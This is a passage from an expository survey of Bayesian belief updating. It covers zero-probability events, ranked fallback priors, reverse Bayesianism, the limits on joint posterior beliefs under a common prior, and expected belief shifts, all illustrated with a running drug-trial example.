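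He would instead keep real-valued probabilities and let some possible events have probability zero. The agent can still tell these events apart from impossible ones, because it also has a list of what is possible. Under one of his proposals, an agent is more confident in A than in B if A has a higher probability, or if A includes every case of B and some others. The agent is therefore more confident in an endless run of heads than in a contradiction, which includes no cases, although both have probability zero.

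His other proposal compares the probabilities of A and B on the assumption that at least one of them is true. For the endless run and the contradiction, these probabilities are 1 and 0. The ratio formula cannot produce them, since it would divide zero by zero. Easwaran points out that other theories of conditional probability can, such as Karl Popper's, which treats conditional probability as a basic notion with its own axioms.

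*Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity* (Thong 2023) gives a counterexample to both of Easwaran's proposals. A machine picks a number between 0 and 1 at random. One interval runs from 0.1 to 0.2 but leaves out 0.2, and another runs from 0.8 to 0.9 and includes both ends. The intervals have the same length, but the second includes one more endpoint. If every possible outcome makes some difference, the second interval should be slightly more likely. Yet both have probability 0.1, and each has probability 1/2 given that the number falls in one of them. Neither proposal can rank the intervals, because neither interval contains the other.

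Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, extends the problem to any proposal of this kind by proving that four claims cannot all be true:

1. Rational degrees of belief are real numbers.
2. A rational agent is more confident in one event than in another exactly when the right relations hold between the two events as sets, or between the agent's numerical degrees of belief, including conditional ones.
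3. If a rational agent gives A a higher conditional probability than B, given that at least one of them happens, it is more confident in A than in B.
4. In a lottery over the whole numbers, there are two particular ways of ranking the events by likelihood, and for each of them some rational agent ranks the events that way.

Other philosophers have defended versions of the first three claims, and Thong argues only that the fourth is plausible. Supporters of infinitesimals can give up the first claim. Easwaran wants to keep it, so he would have to say either that one of the two rankings is irrational or that numbers and sets do not fully determine an agent's confidence. Thong suggested the second option in 2023, proposing that conditional probabilities might settle some comparisons and leave others open.

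### Which arguments apply to a yes-or-no state?

Williamson's coin, the rotated spokes and Thong's lottery all need infinitely many possible outcomes. If the only question is whether a drug works, a prior of one in a million is an ordinary real number, satisfies regularity and breaks no symmetry. Some yes-or-no questions involve infinity, such as whether a coin will land heads forever, but the difficulty comes from the endless sequence of tosses.

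The complaint about stubbornness, by contrast, is strongest with two states. Easwaran answers that a state with probability zero can become likely if the agent learns something else that had probability zero. This is reasonable for the exact landing point of a dart, which only an equally exact measurement could reveal. But every result in the doctor's trials has a positive probability, so no sequence of them would change her mind. Unless she has really ruled out that the drug works, she should give that possibility a positive prior.

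Regularity can apply at most to an agent's initial beliefs, because the first update creates zeros. As Earman points out, if learning by Bayes' rule is rational, some beliefs that violate regularity must be rational too.

### A ranked list of fallback beliefs

Since zeros appear anyway, an agent needs some way of responding when an event with probability zero happens. The economist Roger Myerson's answer, published in 1986, was the conditional probability system, which builds on earlier work by Alfréd Rényi. The agent has a probability distribution ready for every event that is not strictly impossible, including events it thinks have no chance of happening. These distributions must satisfy the chain rule

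P(G | E) = P(G | F) × P(F | E)

whenever G is part of F and F is part of E. If P(F | E) is positive, dividing by it gives Bayes' rule. If it is zero, both sides are zero and P(G | F) can be anything, so the agent has to supply it separately.

Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021), in *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems*, prove that when there are finitely many states, every conditional probability system is equivalent to a ranked list of priors. The agent starts with the prior at the top. If an event has probability zero under that prior, the agent goes down the list to the first prior that gives the event a positive probability, and applies Bayes' rule to it. The paper calls this "ordered surprises". The idea comes from game theory, where a player needs a belief about an opponent who makes a move the player thought would never happen. In 1982, David Kreps and Robert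 Wilson suggested that the player should then turn to the second most likely hypothesis, then the third, and so on.

Suppose a doctor is certain that a drug is useless and that no patient who takes it will recover overnight. Her first fallback is that the drug works, in which case one patient in eight recovers overnight. Her second fallback is that the drug is useless but the pharmacy sent a different drug, which cures everyone overnight. One patient then recovers overnight. This had probability zero under her top prior, so she moves to the first fallback, under which it had probability 1/8. She stops there and concludes that the drug works, even though the recovery was eight times as likely under the second fallback.

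### A threshold and a prior over priors

Ortoleva (2010), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, proposes a rule that takes into account how well each fallback prior predicted the event. His agent assigns a weight to each of several priors, which amounts to a prior over priors, but uses only the one with the highest weight. When news arrives, the agent checks whether the news had a probability above a fixed threshold under that prior. If so, the agent updates it by Bayes' rule. If not, the agent multiplies each prior's weight by the probability of the news under that prior, switches to the prior with the highest product, and applies Bayes' rule to it. Ortoleva calls this the hypothesis-testing model because the agent rejects a prior under which the news was too unlikely, much as a statistician rejects a hypothesis.

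In the table, the doctor has weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 and a threshold of zero. The numbers follow an example by Dominiak and colleagues about a coin that lands on neither face.

| Prior | Weight | Chance of overnight recovery | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug useless | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Drug works | 1/3 | 1/8 | 1/24 |
| Drug useless, wrong tablets | 1/6 | 1 | 1/6 |

The wrong tablets have the highest product, so this doctor still believes that the drug is useless. With the ranked list, the same recovery led to the conclusion that the drug works. Both rules would lead to that conclusion if the hypothesis that the drug works had more than eight times the weight of the wrong tablets. Dominiak and colleagues show that Ortoleva's rule can reproduce any ranked list if each weight is made much larger than the next.

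The reverse is not true, because Ortoleva's rule can break the chain rule. Suppose the doctor learns only that her top prior is wrong. Both fallbacks are equally compatible with this, so she picks the one with more weight and believes that the drug works. She then gives a 1/8 chance to "the drug works and the patient recovers overnight". By the chain rule, this should equal the chance of an overnight recovery, also 1/8, multiplied by the chance that the drug works given that recovery. But if the patient did recover overnight, she would switch to the wrong-tablets fallback, so the second factor is zero and the product is zero instead of 1/8.

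An ordinary Bayesian with the same three weights would average all three priors, starting with a probability of 1/3 that the drug works and ending at 1/5 after the recovery. In Ortoleva's model, the zero arises because the agent uses only one prior and sets aside the others, though it considers them possible. He defends this as realistic, since an investor who relies on one economic model may know of others but not bother to work through them until a financial crisis makes her doubt the first.

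The threshold is there because people often overreact to news they thought unlikely but possible. Suppose the doctor's top prior gives overnight recovery a probability of 0.01 instead of zero. With a threshold of zero, she would use Bayes' rule and still rule out the wrong tablets. With a threshold of 0.05, she would reject her prior and become certain that the pharmacy had made a mistake. Her probability of that mistake would be zero before the trial but would average 0.01 afterward, by her original probabilities. A positive threshold thus lets a signal the agent thought possible give an excluded state a positive probability, but the agent's beliefs no longer average back to the prior. Ordered surprises preserve the average because the agent changes its prior only after events to which it gave zero probability.

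### Are these repairs only temporary?

Earman argues that such methods offer "only temporary relief". One update makes regular beliefs irregular and a complete set of conditional probabilities incomplete. Once the doctor has conditioned on the overnight recovery, she cannot use her updated beliefs to work out what to believe if she learns that the nurse misread the chart and the patient did not recover overnight. She would need a new set of conditional probabilities, and another after the next such surprise.

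She could keep her original ranked list and consult it again with the corrected evidence, but she would have to decide which past observations to withdraw, and Bayes' rule has no procedure for that.

Earman's more serious objection is that nobody has said which conditional probabilities to choose. Many complete sets agree with the doctor's current beliefs and differ only in what she would believe after a surprise, so telling her to choose a set amounts to telling her to choose some way of revising her beliefs. In the example, her belief after the surprise depended entirely on whether she ranked a working drug above a pharmacy error, and neither rule gives a reason for either ranking. The rules are still useful for making an agent's responses consistent with each other, which is what Myerson needed to analyze games.

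An agent can avoid creating new zeros by never becoming certain of its evidence. Richard Jeffrey's rule then averages the posteriors, weighting each by the probability of the evidence that leads to it. If a doctor with the usual prior of 1/5 looks at a smudged report and is 95 percent sure it says "favourable", her new belief is 0.95 × 1/2 + 0.05 × 1/17, or about 0.48. Earman replies that the rule does not help with an event that already has probability zero, because the average then includes an undefined conditional probability.

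### States that nobody thought of

Ranked lists and prior weights both require the agent to have thought of every state in advance. A doctor who considers harm and dismisses it has given it probability zero, but if she has never thought of harm, she has no probability to update. Basieva and colleagues give the example of a mineral on the moon that does not exist on Earth. Before anyone finds it, a geologist can set aside some probability for "something else", but she cannot specify what that is.

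Reverse Bayesianism is one proposal for how to revise probabilities when an agent discovers a new state. It requires the original states' probabilities to keep their ratios to each other, just as the remaining states' probabilities do when Bayes' rule eliminates a state. Suppose a doctor assigns probability 1/5 to a drug working and 4/5 to it being useless, then discovers that drugs of this type can be harmful. If she assigns harm a probability of 0.1, the other two states must share the remaining 0.9 in the same 1 to 4 ratio, so they get 0.18 and 0.72. If she later rules harm out, Bayes' rule returns her to 1/5 and 4/5. Reverse Bayesianism does not determine the new state's probability, so she has to choose the 0.1 herself.

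Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, tested whether people revise their beliefs in this way. In two preregistered experiments, participants encountered an event they had not foreseen. The test was whether the relative likelihoods they gave to the familiar possibilities stayed the same afterward. Participants did not systematically depart from the rule. They also did not seem to expect an unknown event when they had no reasonable way to foresee one, which suggests they were not holding back much probability for "something else".

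The later version of the study, *Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events* (2024), identifies a limit to this result. People kept the old ratios when the new situation still contained elements of the old one. If the whole situation might have changed, they eventually gave up their earlier beliefs and formed a completely different view. This response is closer to Ortoleva's change of paradigm than to reverse Bayesianism. For example, a doctor has reason to keep her old ratios if she learns of a new side effect, but not if she learns that the trial used a different drug.

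### Do people move off zero?

Basieva and colleagues studied the other case, in which people know about a possibility but dismiss it. In two experiments, participants read a story about the theft of a woman's jewellery and rated the probability that each character was the thief. The story placed her husband, John, and their son, Chad, beyond suspicion, and participants rated them accordingly. The experimenters then revealed new information, such as a strong motive for Chad, and asked for new ratings. In 20 percent of cases, participants went from zero to high confidence in a single step.

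If those zeros were exact, the participants violated Bayes' rule. But someone who says "zero" may mean a small number. If the true figure was one in 250, reaching 80 percent would take evidence about a thousand times as likely if Chad was guilty as if he was innocent. A motive alone is rarely such strong evidence, but readers of a mystery may also treat the writer's mention of a motive as a clue, which would strengthen the evidence. Some participants may never have seriously considered Chad until the new information drew attention to him, in which case their zero was closer to a missing probability than to a firm judgement.

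Basieva and colleagues prefer to model the jump with the mathematics of quantum theory, but they don't claim that the brain is a quantum device. In their model, a detective's belief is an arrow of length 1 in a space with one direction for each suspect. The probability that a suspect is guilty is the square of the arrow's component in that suspect's direction. Suppose the detective divides her belief equally between the first two of three suspects, so the third has probability zero. A new piece of evidence is represented by the direction halfway between those of the second and third suspects. If she finds that evidence, the arrow moves to that direction, and the third suspect's probability jumps from zero to 1/2.

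This model also breaks the averaging property. By the quantum rule, the evidence turns up with probability 1/4, in which case the third suspect's probability becomes 1/2. If the evidence does not turn up, the arrow swings to a different direction and that probability becomes 1/6. The detective's expected probability for the third suspect is therefore 1/4 × 1/2 + 3/4 × 1/6 = 1/4, although her prior probability was zero.

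## Which patterns of private beliefs can a common prior produce?

The detective in the quantum model initially gives the third suspect no chance of guilt, but her expected posterior is 1/4, so she cannot be using Bayes' rule. Anyone who knows an agent's prior and how often the agent reaches each posterior can apply the same test by checking whether the posteriors average to the prior. This is the only possible test for a single agent, because any pattern that passes could come from some signal. Groups face further limits, because each agent's beliefs can pass the test separately even when no common prior could produce all of them together.

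### The splitting lemma

Let f(q) be the probability that an agent ends with posterior q, and suppose these posteriors average to p, with p strictly between 0 and 1. According to the splitting lemma, which goes back to the statistician David Blackwell in 1951, some signal produces exactly this distribution. To construct it, label each signal with the belief it should lead to, and send the signal labelled q with probability

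f(q) × q/p if theta = 1, and

f(q) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) if theta = 0.

Private beliefs always have these frequencies in the two states, so the construction simply uses them as instructions. The first set of probabilities adds up to 1 because the products f(q) × q add up to the mean, p. The second set does too, because the products f(q) × (1 − q) add up to 1 − p. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior after the signal labelled q:

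f(q) × q / [f(q) × q + f(q) × (1 − q)] = q.

The denominator is the total probability of the signal, and it equals f(q), as required.

For example, suppose the prior probability that a drug works is 1/5, and someone wants a trial that leaves doctors' belief at 1/2 with probability 0.4 and at zero with probability 0.6. These beliefs average 0.2, so such a trial exists. By the formulas, it must give a favourable result every time for a working drug and a quarter of the time for a useless one. The trial in the running example brings doctors to 1/2 with a probability of only 0.32. No trial can do so with a probability above 0.4, because a belief that starts at p has at most a p/x chance of reaching x.

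Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced the theory of Bayesian persuasion in 2011. In this theory, a sender such as a drug company can choose whichever distribution of posteriors with mean p is most useful to it because, by the lemma, some signal will produce that distribution.

### Agreeing to disagree

In *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, Arieli and colleagues give a simple case that no common prior can produce, in which one agent's belief is 1/5 exactly when another's is 2/5. Suppose the prior is 3/10. Half of the time the first doctor's belief is 1/5 and the second's is 2/5, and the rest of the time the reverse is true. Each doctor's beliefs average to the prior, so by the splitting lemma some signal could produce either doctor's beliefs alone.

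In the cases where the first doctor's belief is 1/5, the drug must work one fifth of the time, because a drug works with probability x given that a doctor's private belief is x. But these are also the cases in which the second doctor's belief is 2/5, so the drug must work two fifths of the time, which is a contradiction.

This reasoning underlies Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem, which states that if two agents have a common prior and their posteriors are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. Something is common knowledge among agents if they all know it, all know that they all know it, and so on without end. In the example, each doctor can work out the other's belief from their own, and each knows that the other can do this, so their beliefs are common knowledge. The general proof uses a set of cases that both agents recognise whenever it occurs and in which neither agent's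 belief varies. Both beliefs must equal the fraction of those cases in which theta = 1, so they are the same.

The doctors in the running example hold different beliefs 32 percent of the time. This does not contradict the theorem, because their disagreement is not common knowledge. A doctor whose belief is 1/2 thinks her colleague's belief is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/17.

### How often can two agents disagree?

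Aumann's theorem rules out one extreme, but a pattern can be impossible even if the agents never have common knowledge of a disagreement. The statisticians Philip Dawid, Morris DeGroot and Julia Mortera found the exact condition for two agents in 1995. Choose any set A1 of beliefs for the first agent and any set A2 for the second. Let M1 be the average of q1 when cases with q1 outside A1 count as zero, and define M2 in the same way. The condition is

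P(q1 in A1, q2 not in A2) ≥ M1 − M2 ≥ −P(q2 in A2, q1 not in A1).

Any common prior must satisfy this condition. M1 is the probability that theta = 1 and q1 is in A1, and M2 is the probability that theta = 1 and q2 is in A2. Cases that belong to both events cancel in M1 - M2. The rest of M1 comes from cases with q1 in A1 and q2 outside A2, so M1 - M2 cannot exceed the probability of those cases. Swapping the agents gives the other inequality.

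Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera proved the harder converse, that every pattern satisfying the condition for every pair of sets comes from some information structure. Arieli and colleagues point out that the condition is a quantitative form of Aumann's theorem. If both outer probabilities are zero, the agents recognise the same event and M1 must equal M2. If both are small, M1 and M2 must be close. Checking the condition only for intervals of beliefs is not enough, because Arieli and colleagues construct a pattern that satisfies it for every pair of intervals but that no information structure can produce.

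The condition shows how far the doctors must depart from perfect disagreement. Suppose each still holds 1/5 half of the time and 2/5 the other half, but they agree with probability c. Taking A1 as the belief 2/5 and A2 as the belief 1/5 gives M1 = 0.2 and M2 = 0.1. The left-hand probability is the chance that both hold 2/5, which is c/2. This must be at least M1 − M2 = 0.1, so c must be at least 0.2. No other pair of sets gives a stricter limit, so the doctors can disagree at most 80 percent of the time, as in this table.

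| Beliefs | Drug works | Drug does not work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 2/5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| First 2/5, second 1/5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| First 1/5, second 2/5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Both 1/5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The problem becomes much easier if one describes the beliefs separately for each state. *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* proves that the only requirement is then for each agent's own beliefs to have the right frequencies in each state, so the agents' beliefs can be correlated in any way within a state.

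In the running example, each trial is wrong with probability 1/5 in either state, and the doctors disagree when exactly one trial is wrong. The probability of disagreement ranges from 0, if the trials are wrong only together, to 2/5, if they are never both wrong. For any accuracy a above 1/2, two such agents must agree with probability at least 2a − 1, so disagreement is rare when signals are very accurate.

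### A dealer who profits from impossible beliefs

With three or more agents, every pair can satisfy the condition while the whole group does not. Arieli and colleagues give a condition for any number of agents by imagining a dealer who trades tickets that pay $1 if theta = 1. An agent with belief q values a ticket at q dollars, so it will buy or sell at that price. The dealer decides in advance how many tickets, t_i(q_i), to sell to agent i at each belief q_i. This number lies between −1 and 1, and is negative when the dealer buys.

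Each trade depends only on the agent's own belief, so the agent learns nothing from it and expects to break even. The dealer's expected profit must then be zero as well. But the dealer receives the sum of t_i(q_i) × q_i, and pays out at most $1 for each ticket sold beyond those bought. Any tickets left over are worth at least nothing. The beliefs must therefore satisfy

E[sum of t_i(q_i) × q_i − max(0, sum of t_i(q_i))] ≤ 0.

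Arieli and colleagues prove that a common prior can produce a pattern exactly when this holds for every such plan. The case of 1/5 and 2/5 fails because the dealer can buy a ticket for 20 cents from the doctor with the lower belief, sell it to the other for 40 cents, and keep 20 cents whether or not the drug works.

Less obviously, a common prior cannot give three agents independent beliefs that are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It can give two agents such beliefs. For example, each agent could see one of two independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with theta = 1 if the numbers add up to more than 1. An agent who sees s then has a posterior of s, since the other number exceeds 1 − s with probability s.

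A common prior cannot produce independent, uniformly distributed beliefs for three agents. Suppose the dealer sells a ticket to every agent whose belief is above 2/3 and buys one from every agent whose belief is below 1/3. The dealer takes in an average of 2/9 of a dollar from each agent, or 2/3 in total. Supplying the tickets costs at most 5/9 on average, which leaves a profit of at least 1/9. This profit would be impossible under a common prior, even though every pair of agents satisfies the two-agent condition.

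### What conditional independence adds

Conditional independence restricts the possible patterns further. The covariance of two beliefs is the average of (q1 − p) × (q2 − p), and it is positive if the beliefs tend to be on the same side of the prior. If the signals are conditionally independent, the beliefs vary separately within each state, so only the state can make them move together. Let g1 be the first agent's mean posterior when theta = 1 minus its mean posterior when theta = 0, and define g2 in the same way for the second agent. The covariance is then

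p(1 − p) × g1 × g2.

In the running example, a doctor's belief averages 0.412 if the drug works and 0.147 if it does not. The gap is 0.265, so the covariance is 0.16 × 0.265², or about 0.011.

The gap is never negative. The covariance between an agent's belief q and theta is p(1 − p) × g, because theta has only two values. It also equals the variance of q, because theta averages q among all the cases in which the agent holds q. Hence

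g = variance of q / [p(1 − p)].

Two agents with conditionally independent signals therefore cannot have negatively correlated beliefs, and the covariance is zero only if at least one of them learns nothing.

Dependent signals allow a negative covariance. For p = 1/2, Arieli and colleagues show that the lowest possible value is −1/32, and that this pattern reaches it:

| State | First agent's belief | Second agent's belief | Probability |
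|---|---|---|---|
| theta = 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| theta = 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/8 |
| theta = 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| theta = 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/8 |

The first agent sees a signal that is right three times in four. The second agent learns the truth whenever that signal is wrong, and otherwise learns nothing and stays at 1/2. So the second agent's belief moves only when the first agent's has moved the wrong way, and it moves in the opposite direction.

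To see why the covariance cannot be lower, take the square of

(q1 − p) + (q2 − p) − (theta − p)/2

and average it. Each belief's covariance with theta equals its own variance, so the variances of the two beliefs cancel. This leaves twice the covariance of the beliefs plus p(1 − p)/4. An average of squares cannot be negative, so the covariance is at least −p(1 − p)/8, which is −1/32 when p = 1/2.

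Replacing (theta − p)/2 with (theta − p) shows that the average squared difference between two agents' beliefs is at most p(1 − p). Telling one agent the truth and the other nothing reaches this limit. In the running example, the limit is 0.16, while two doctors with separate trials have an average squared difference of 0.062. *A Population's Feasible Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2022) extends the result to any even number of agents, measuring polarization by the variance of beliefs across the population. The most polarizing policy is to tell half the population the truth and the other half nothing.

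### Independent signals and independent beliefs

The doctors' beliefs are correlated even though their signals are independent given the state. But two informative beliefs about the same fact can also be independent. Suppose a drug works if at least two of three fair coins land heads, and each of three doctors sees a different coin. The prior is 1/2. A doctor who sees heads moves to 3/4, because the drug works unless both of the other coins land tails. A doctor who sees tails moves to 1/4. The coins are independent, so the doctors' beliefs are too.

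This is possible because the signals are dependent given the state. If the drug works, a doctor who saw tails can be sure that both colleagues saw heads. Any two coins both land heads in half of the cases in which the drug works, compared with 9/16 if they were independent given the state. The doctors therefore tend to be wrong at different times, which exactly offsets the positive correlation that comes from the state.

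This offset works only if the signals are not too accurate. Suppose the prior is 1/2 and two agents each have a signal with accuracy a. The agents must agree with probability at least 2a − 1. Independent beliefs would agree half of the time, so they are possible only if a is at most 3/4. At an accuracy of 2/3, the agents could agree as little as a third of the time, in which case an agent with the higher belief would think the other probably held the lower one. At the running example's accuracy of 4/5, they would have to agree at least 60 percent of the time.

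The number of agents also matters. Arieli and Babichenko consider a population in which everyone holds either 1/4 or 3/4 and the prior is 1/2. The share of agents at 3/4 must average 3/4 when theta = 1 and 1/4 when theta = 0. Any distribution of shares is possible if it can be split between the two states so that these averages hold. If a fourth doctor had an independent belief of the same kind, the number of doctors at 3/4 would be distributed like the number of heads in four fair coin tosses. Even if the drug worked in exactly the half of cases with the most heads, the share in those cases would average only 11/16, below the required 3/4, so at most three doctors can have independent beliefs of this kind.

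More generally, Arieli and colleagues prove that if agents' beliefs are independent and identically distributed, the number of agents is limited unless none of them learns anything. When the beliefs are independent, the average of [(theta − p) − Σ(q_i − p)]² is p(1 − p) minus the sum of the beliefs' variances. Because the average of a square cannot be negative, the variances cannot add up to more than p(1 − p), however the signals arise.

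### When agents misunderstand their signals

All these limits assume that signals occur with the probabilities the agents expect. Molavi asks what an observer can still rule out without that assumption. The observer sees the shared prior of a large group of agents and the distribution of their posteriors, but does not know how they think their signals arise.

If every doctor starts at 1/5 and ends at 1/2, they may all still be using Bayes' rule, even though their average belief has more than doubled. They might all be relying on the trial that gives a favourable result to every working drug and a quarter of useless ones. They expected a favourable result with probability 0.4, and an unfavourable one would have lowered their belief to zero. If a fault in the test kits made every result favourable, each doctor would end at 1/2 by correctly applying Bayes' rule to a false description of the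 trial.

Molavi's example has two equally likely states. After the signals arrive, a quarter of the agents assign theta = 1 a probability of 0.8, and the rest are certain of it. The average posterior is 0.95. The following is one possible set of beliefs about the signals that would explain this.

| | Signal leading to 0.8 | Signal leading to 1 | Signal that never occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| theta = 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
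| theta = 0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.4375 |

The agents thought there was a 0.4375 chance of a signal that would have lowered their beliefs to zero. By their own probabilities, their posteriors average 0.5, which equals the prior. The observer sees only the two signals that raised their beliefs.

Molavi's theorem states exactly which patterns one can explain in this way. There must be a constant c such that, for every event A,

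mean posterior probability of A ≤ c × prior probability of A.

The mean posterior must be uniformly absolutely continuous with respect to the prior. This condition is necessary because Molavi does not let agents dismiss signals that really occur, so a signal's true probability is at most a constant c times the probability the agents gave it. The posteriors average to the prior when weighted by the agents' own probabilities, so they average to at most c times the prior when weighted by the true probabilities.

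For the converse, when c is greater than 1, let the agents expect the observed signals with a total probability of 1/c and an unseen signal with the remaining probability. Their belief in A after the unseen signal has to be

[c × prior probability of A − mean posterior probability of A] / (c − 1),

so that everything averages back to the prior. The theorem's condition ensures that this is never negative.

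With two states and a prior strictly between 0 and 1, some value of c always works, so the observer cannot rule out any distribution of posteriors. If the prior is zero, the mean posterior must be zero, and so must every posterior. Agents who misunderstand their signals therefore still give zero probability to states they had excluded, but their posteriors need not average to the prior. They do if c = 1, which is the case when the agents expect each signal with its true probability.

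Eran Shmaya and Leeat Yariv made an intermediate assumption in 2016. Their agents can be wrong about how likely the signals are, but not about which signals can occur. With two states, the three assumptions lead to these tests:

| What agents believe about signals | What the posteriors must satisfy |
|---|---|
| The true probabilities | They average to the prior |
| Wrong probabilities, but only for signals that do occur | Some are above the prior and some below, or all equal it |
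| Possibly also signals that never occur | No restriction, unless the prior is 0 or 1 |

The doctors who all moved from 1/5 to 1/2 pass only the last test.

The first row is more demanding than it looks, because all of the agents in Molavi's model face the same state. Suppose the drug works, and the doctors know exactly how accurate their trials are. Each expected a favourable result with probability 0.32, but 80 percent of them get one. Their posteriors therefore average 0.41 rather than 0.2, even though they have made no mistake about the trial. An observer would find an average of 0.2 only by following doctors across many drugs, one in five of which works.

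In *Misspecified Bayesianism*, Molavi (2025) describes a sufficient condition: the prior contains a "grain" of the average posterior, meaning that the prior is a mixture of that average and some other distribution. This condition can rule out some patterns when the unknown quantity has no upper or lower limit. If the average posterior has heavier tails than the prior, its probabilities for extreme values eventually exceed any fixed multiple of the prior's.

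An observer can rule out more by asking agents beforehand what they expect to believe. Aislinn Bohren and Daniel Hauser study this case. If the doctors who all ended at 1/2 used Bayes' rule, they must have expected some chance of ending below 1/5. A doctor who had said she was sure to reach 1/2 would have contradicted her own prior.

One can also require a plausible reason for the agents' mistaken beliefs about signals. In *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) model an agent who only partly trusts what others say about a signal's accuracy. The agent uses a weighted average of the stated likelihoods and those from an alternative description. For example, a doctor might give equal weight to a trial's stated accuracy of 80 percent and to the possibility that its result is a coin flip. She then treats the trial as 65 percent accurate, so her belief rises from 0.2 to 0.32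 after a favourable result and falls to 0.12 after an unfavourable one. These two beliefs average 0.2 when weighted by the probabilities she assigns to the results, but only 0.18 when weighted by the probabilities that the stated accuracy implies.

An observer could test for her distrust. If the stated probability of a favourable result were ten times lower in both states, an ordinary Bayesian's posterior would not change, but the doctor's belief would rise only to 0.22, because a coin flip would then explain the result much better than the stated probabilities do.

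## When can a change of belief be predicted in advance?

The doctor who only half trusts a trial expects her belief to average 0.2 afterward, while someone who accepts the trial's stated accuracy expects her belief to average 0.18, because they give the results different probabilities. Two people who agree about the trial's accuracy can also give its results different probabilities if one knows more about the drug or began with a different prior. That person can then expect the other's belief to move in a particular direction. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can rationally expect such a shift in their own belief.

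### An observer who knows the truth

Suppose a doctor assigns a prior probability of 0.2 to a drug working and is about to run one trial. An observer who already knows whether the drug works expects the doctor's belief after the trial to average 0.41 if it works and 0.15 if it is useless, the same averages as in the covariance calculation. The doctor doesn't know which average applies, so she weights the first by 0.2 and the second by 0.8. Her expected belief after the trial is therefore 0.2, the same as her prior.

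In both cases the observer expects the doctor to move toward the truth. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove that this holds for any signal and any number of states. The posterior probability of the true state, averaged over the signals that state produces, is at least its prior probability.

A short proof starts from Bayes' rule, which gives P(s | theta = 1) = P(s) × q(s)/p. The average posterior when theta = 1 is therefore the sum of P(s) × q(s)²/p over all signals, or the overall average of q² divided by p. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, and the average of q is p. So

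E[q | theta = 1] = p + (variance of q)/p.

A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if no signal ever changes the belief. In the running example the variance is 0.042, so the average is 0.2 + 0.042/0.2, or 0.41. With more than two states, theta = 1 can stand for any one of them and theta = 0 for all the rest.

Francetich and Kreps asked many economists and statisticians whether they knew this result. None did, though none found it surprising. The statistician I. J. Good had published a stronger version in 1965, which he credited to Turing, showing that the average logarithm of the true state's probability also rises. If the drug works, the logarithm of the doctor's probability that it works starts at −1.61 and averages −1.12 after one trial.

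A belief can still be more likely to move away from the truth than toward it. Francetich and Kreps describe Alice, who thinks there is a 0.1 chance that a die is loaded, in which case it shows a five with probability 1/5 instead of 1/6. If the die is loaded, her next throw still has an 80 percent chance of not being a five, which would lower her probability that it is loaded to 0.096. A five would raise it to 0.118. Her expected probability after throwing a loaded die is therefore 0.1006, only just above her prior.

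The logarithmic version also limits the chance that a Bayesian goes far wrong. If a state is true and has prior probability p, the chance that its probability ever falls below a small number ε is at most ln(p)/ln(ε). If a drug works and the doctor's prior that it works is 1/5, the limit for ε = 0.001 is 23 percent. A simpler argument gives a much lower limit here. When the doctor's belief first falls below 0.001, the chance that the drug works is below 0.001. The chance that the drug works and her belief falls that far is therefore also below 0.001. Dividing by 0.2, the prior chance that the drug works, gives a limit of 0.5 percent.

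### An observer with a different prior

Suppose the observer doesn't know the state but gives the drug a probability of 1/2 of working. The doctor still starts at 1/5, and the observer and doctor agree about the trial's accuracy. The observer weights the two averages equally, so he expects the doctor's belief to rise to (0.41 + 0.15)/2, or 0.28. After two trials the averages are 0.577 and 0.106, so he expects 0.34.

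For an observer with prior r and an agent with prior p, the expected belief is

p + (r − p) × g,

where g is again the gap between the agent's average posteriors in the two states. One trial gives g = 0.265, and two give g = 0.471. Since g lies between 0 and 1, the observer expects the agent to cover a fraction g of the distance between their priors. The doctor can apply the same reasoning to the observer.

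| | Before | After one trial | After two trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer's expectation of the doctor's belief | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Doctor's expectation of the observer's belief | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

Each expects the evidence to move the other's belief toward their own. Each also expects their own belief to stay where it is on average, so neither expects the two beliefs to meet at 0.34.

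*Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) proves in general that an observer expects the other person's average estimate to move toward the observer's own prior estimate but not past it, and to move further when the signal is more informative. Here, one signal is more informative than another if adding random noise to the first could reproduce the second. With two states, the formula explains all three parts of the result. Noise lowers g because a doctor who sees a noisy result holds an average of the beliefs that the clean results would have given her, so her beliefs vary less.

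Both people therefore expect more information to reduce their disagreement, although a particular result can increase it. If two doctors start with probabilities of 1/17 and 1/5, a favourable result raises them to 1/5 and 1/2, which widens the gap from 0.14 to 0.30. An unfavourable result, which both doctors think is more likely, narrows the gap to 0.04.

With more than two states, the theorem needs two extra conditions. Higher signals must point consistently to higher states, and the ratio of one person's prior to the other's must keep rising, or keep falling, from each state to the next. Without the second condition, an observer can expect the other person's estimate to move away from the observer's own. Suppose a drug shortens an illness by zero, one or four days. Anne gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so her estimate is 1.1 days. Bob gives them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25,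 so his is 1.25. A test will reveal only whether the drug has any effect, and Bob's estimate will then be either 0 or 2.5 days. Anne thinks an effect is 80 percent likely, so she expects his estimate to rise to 2 days on average, further from her own.

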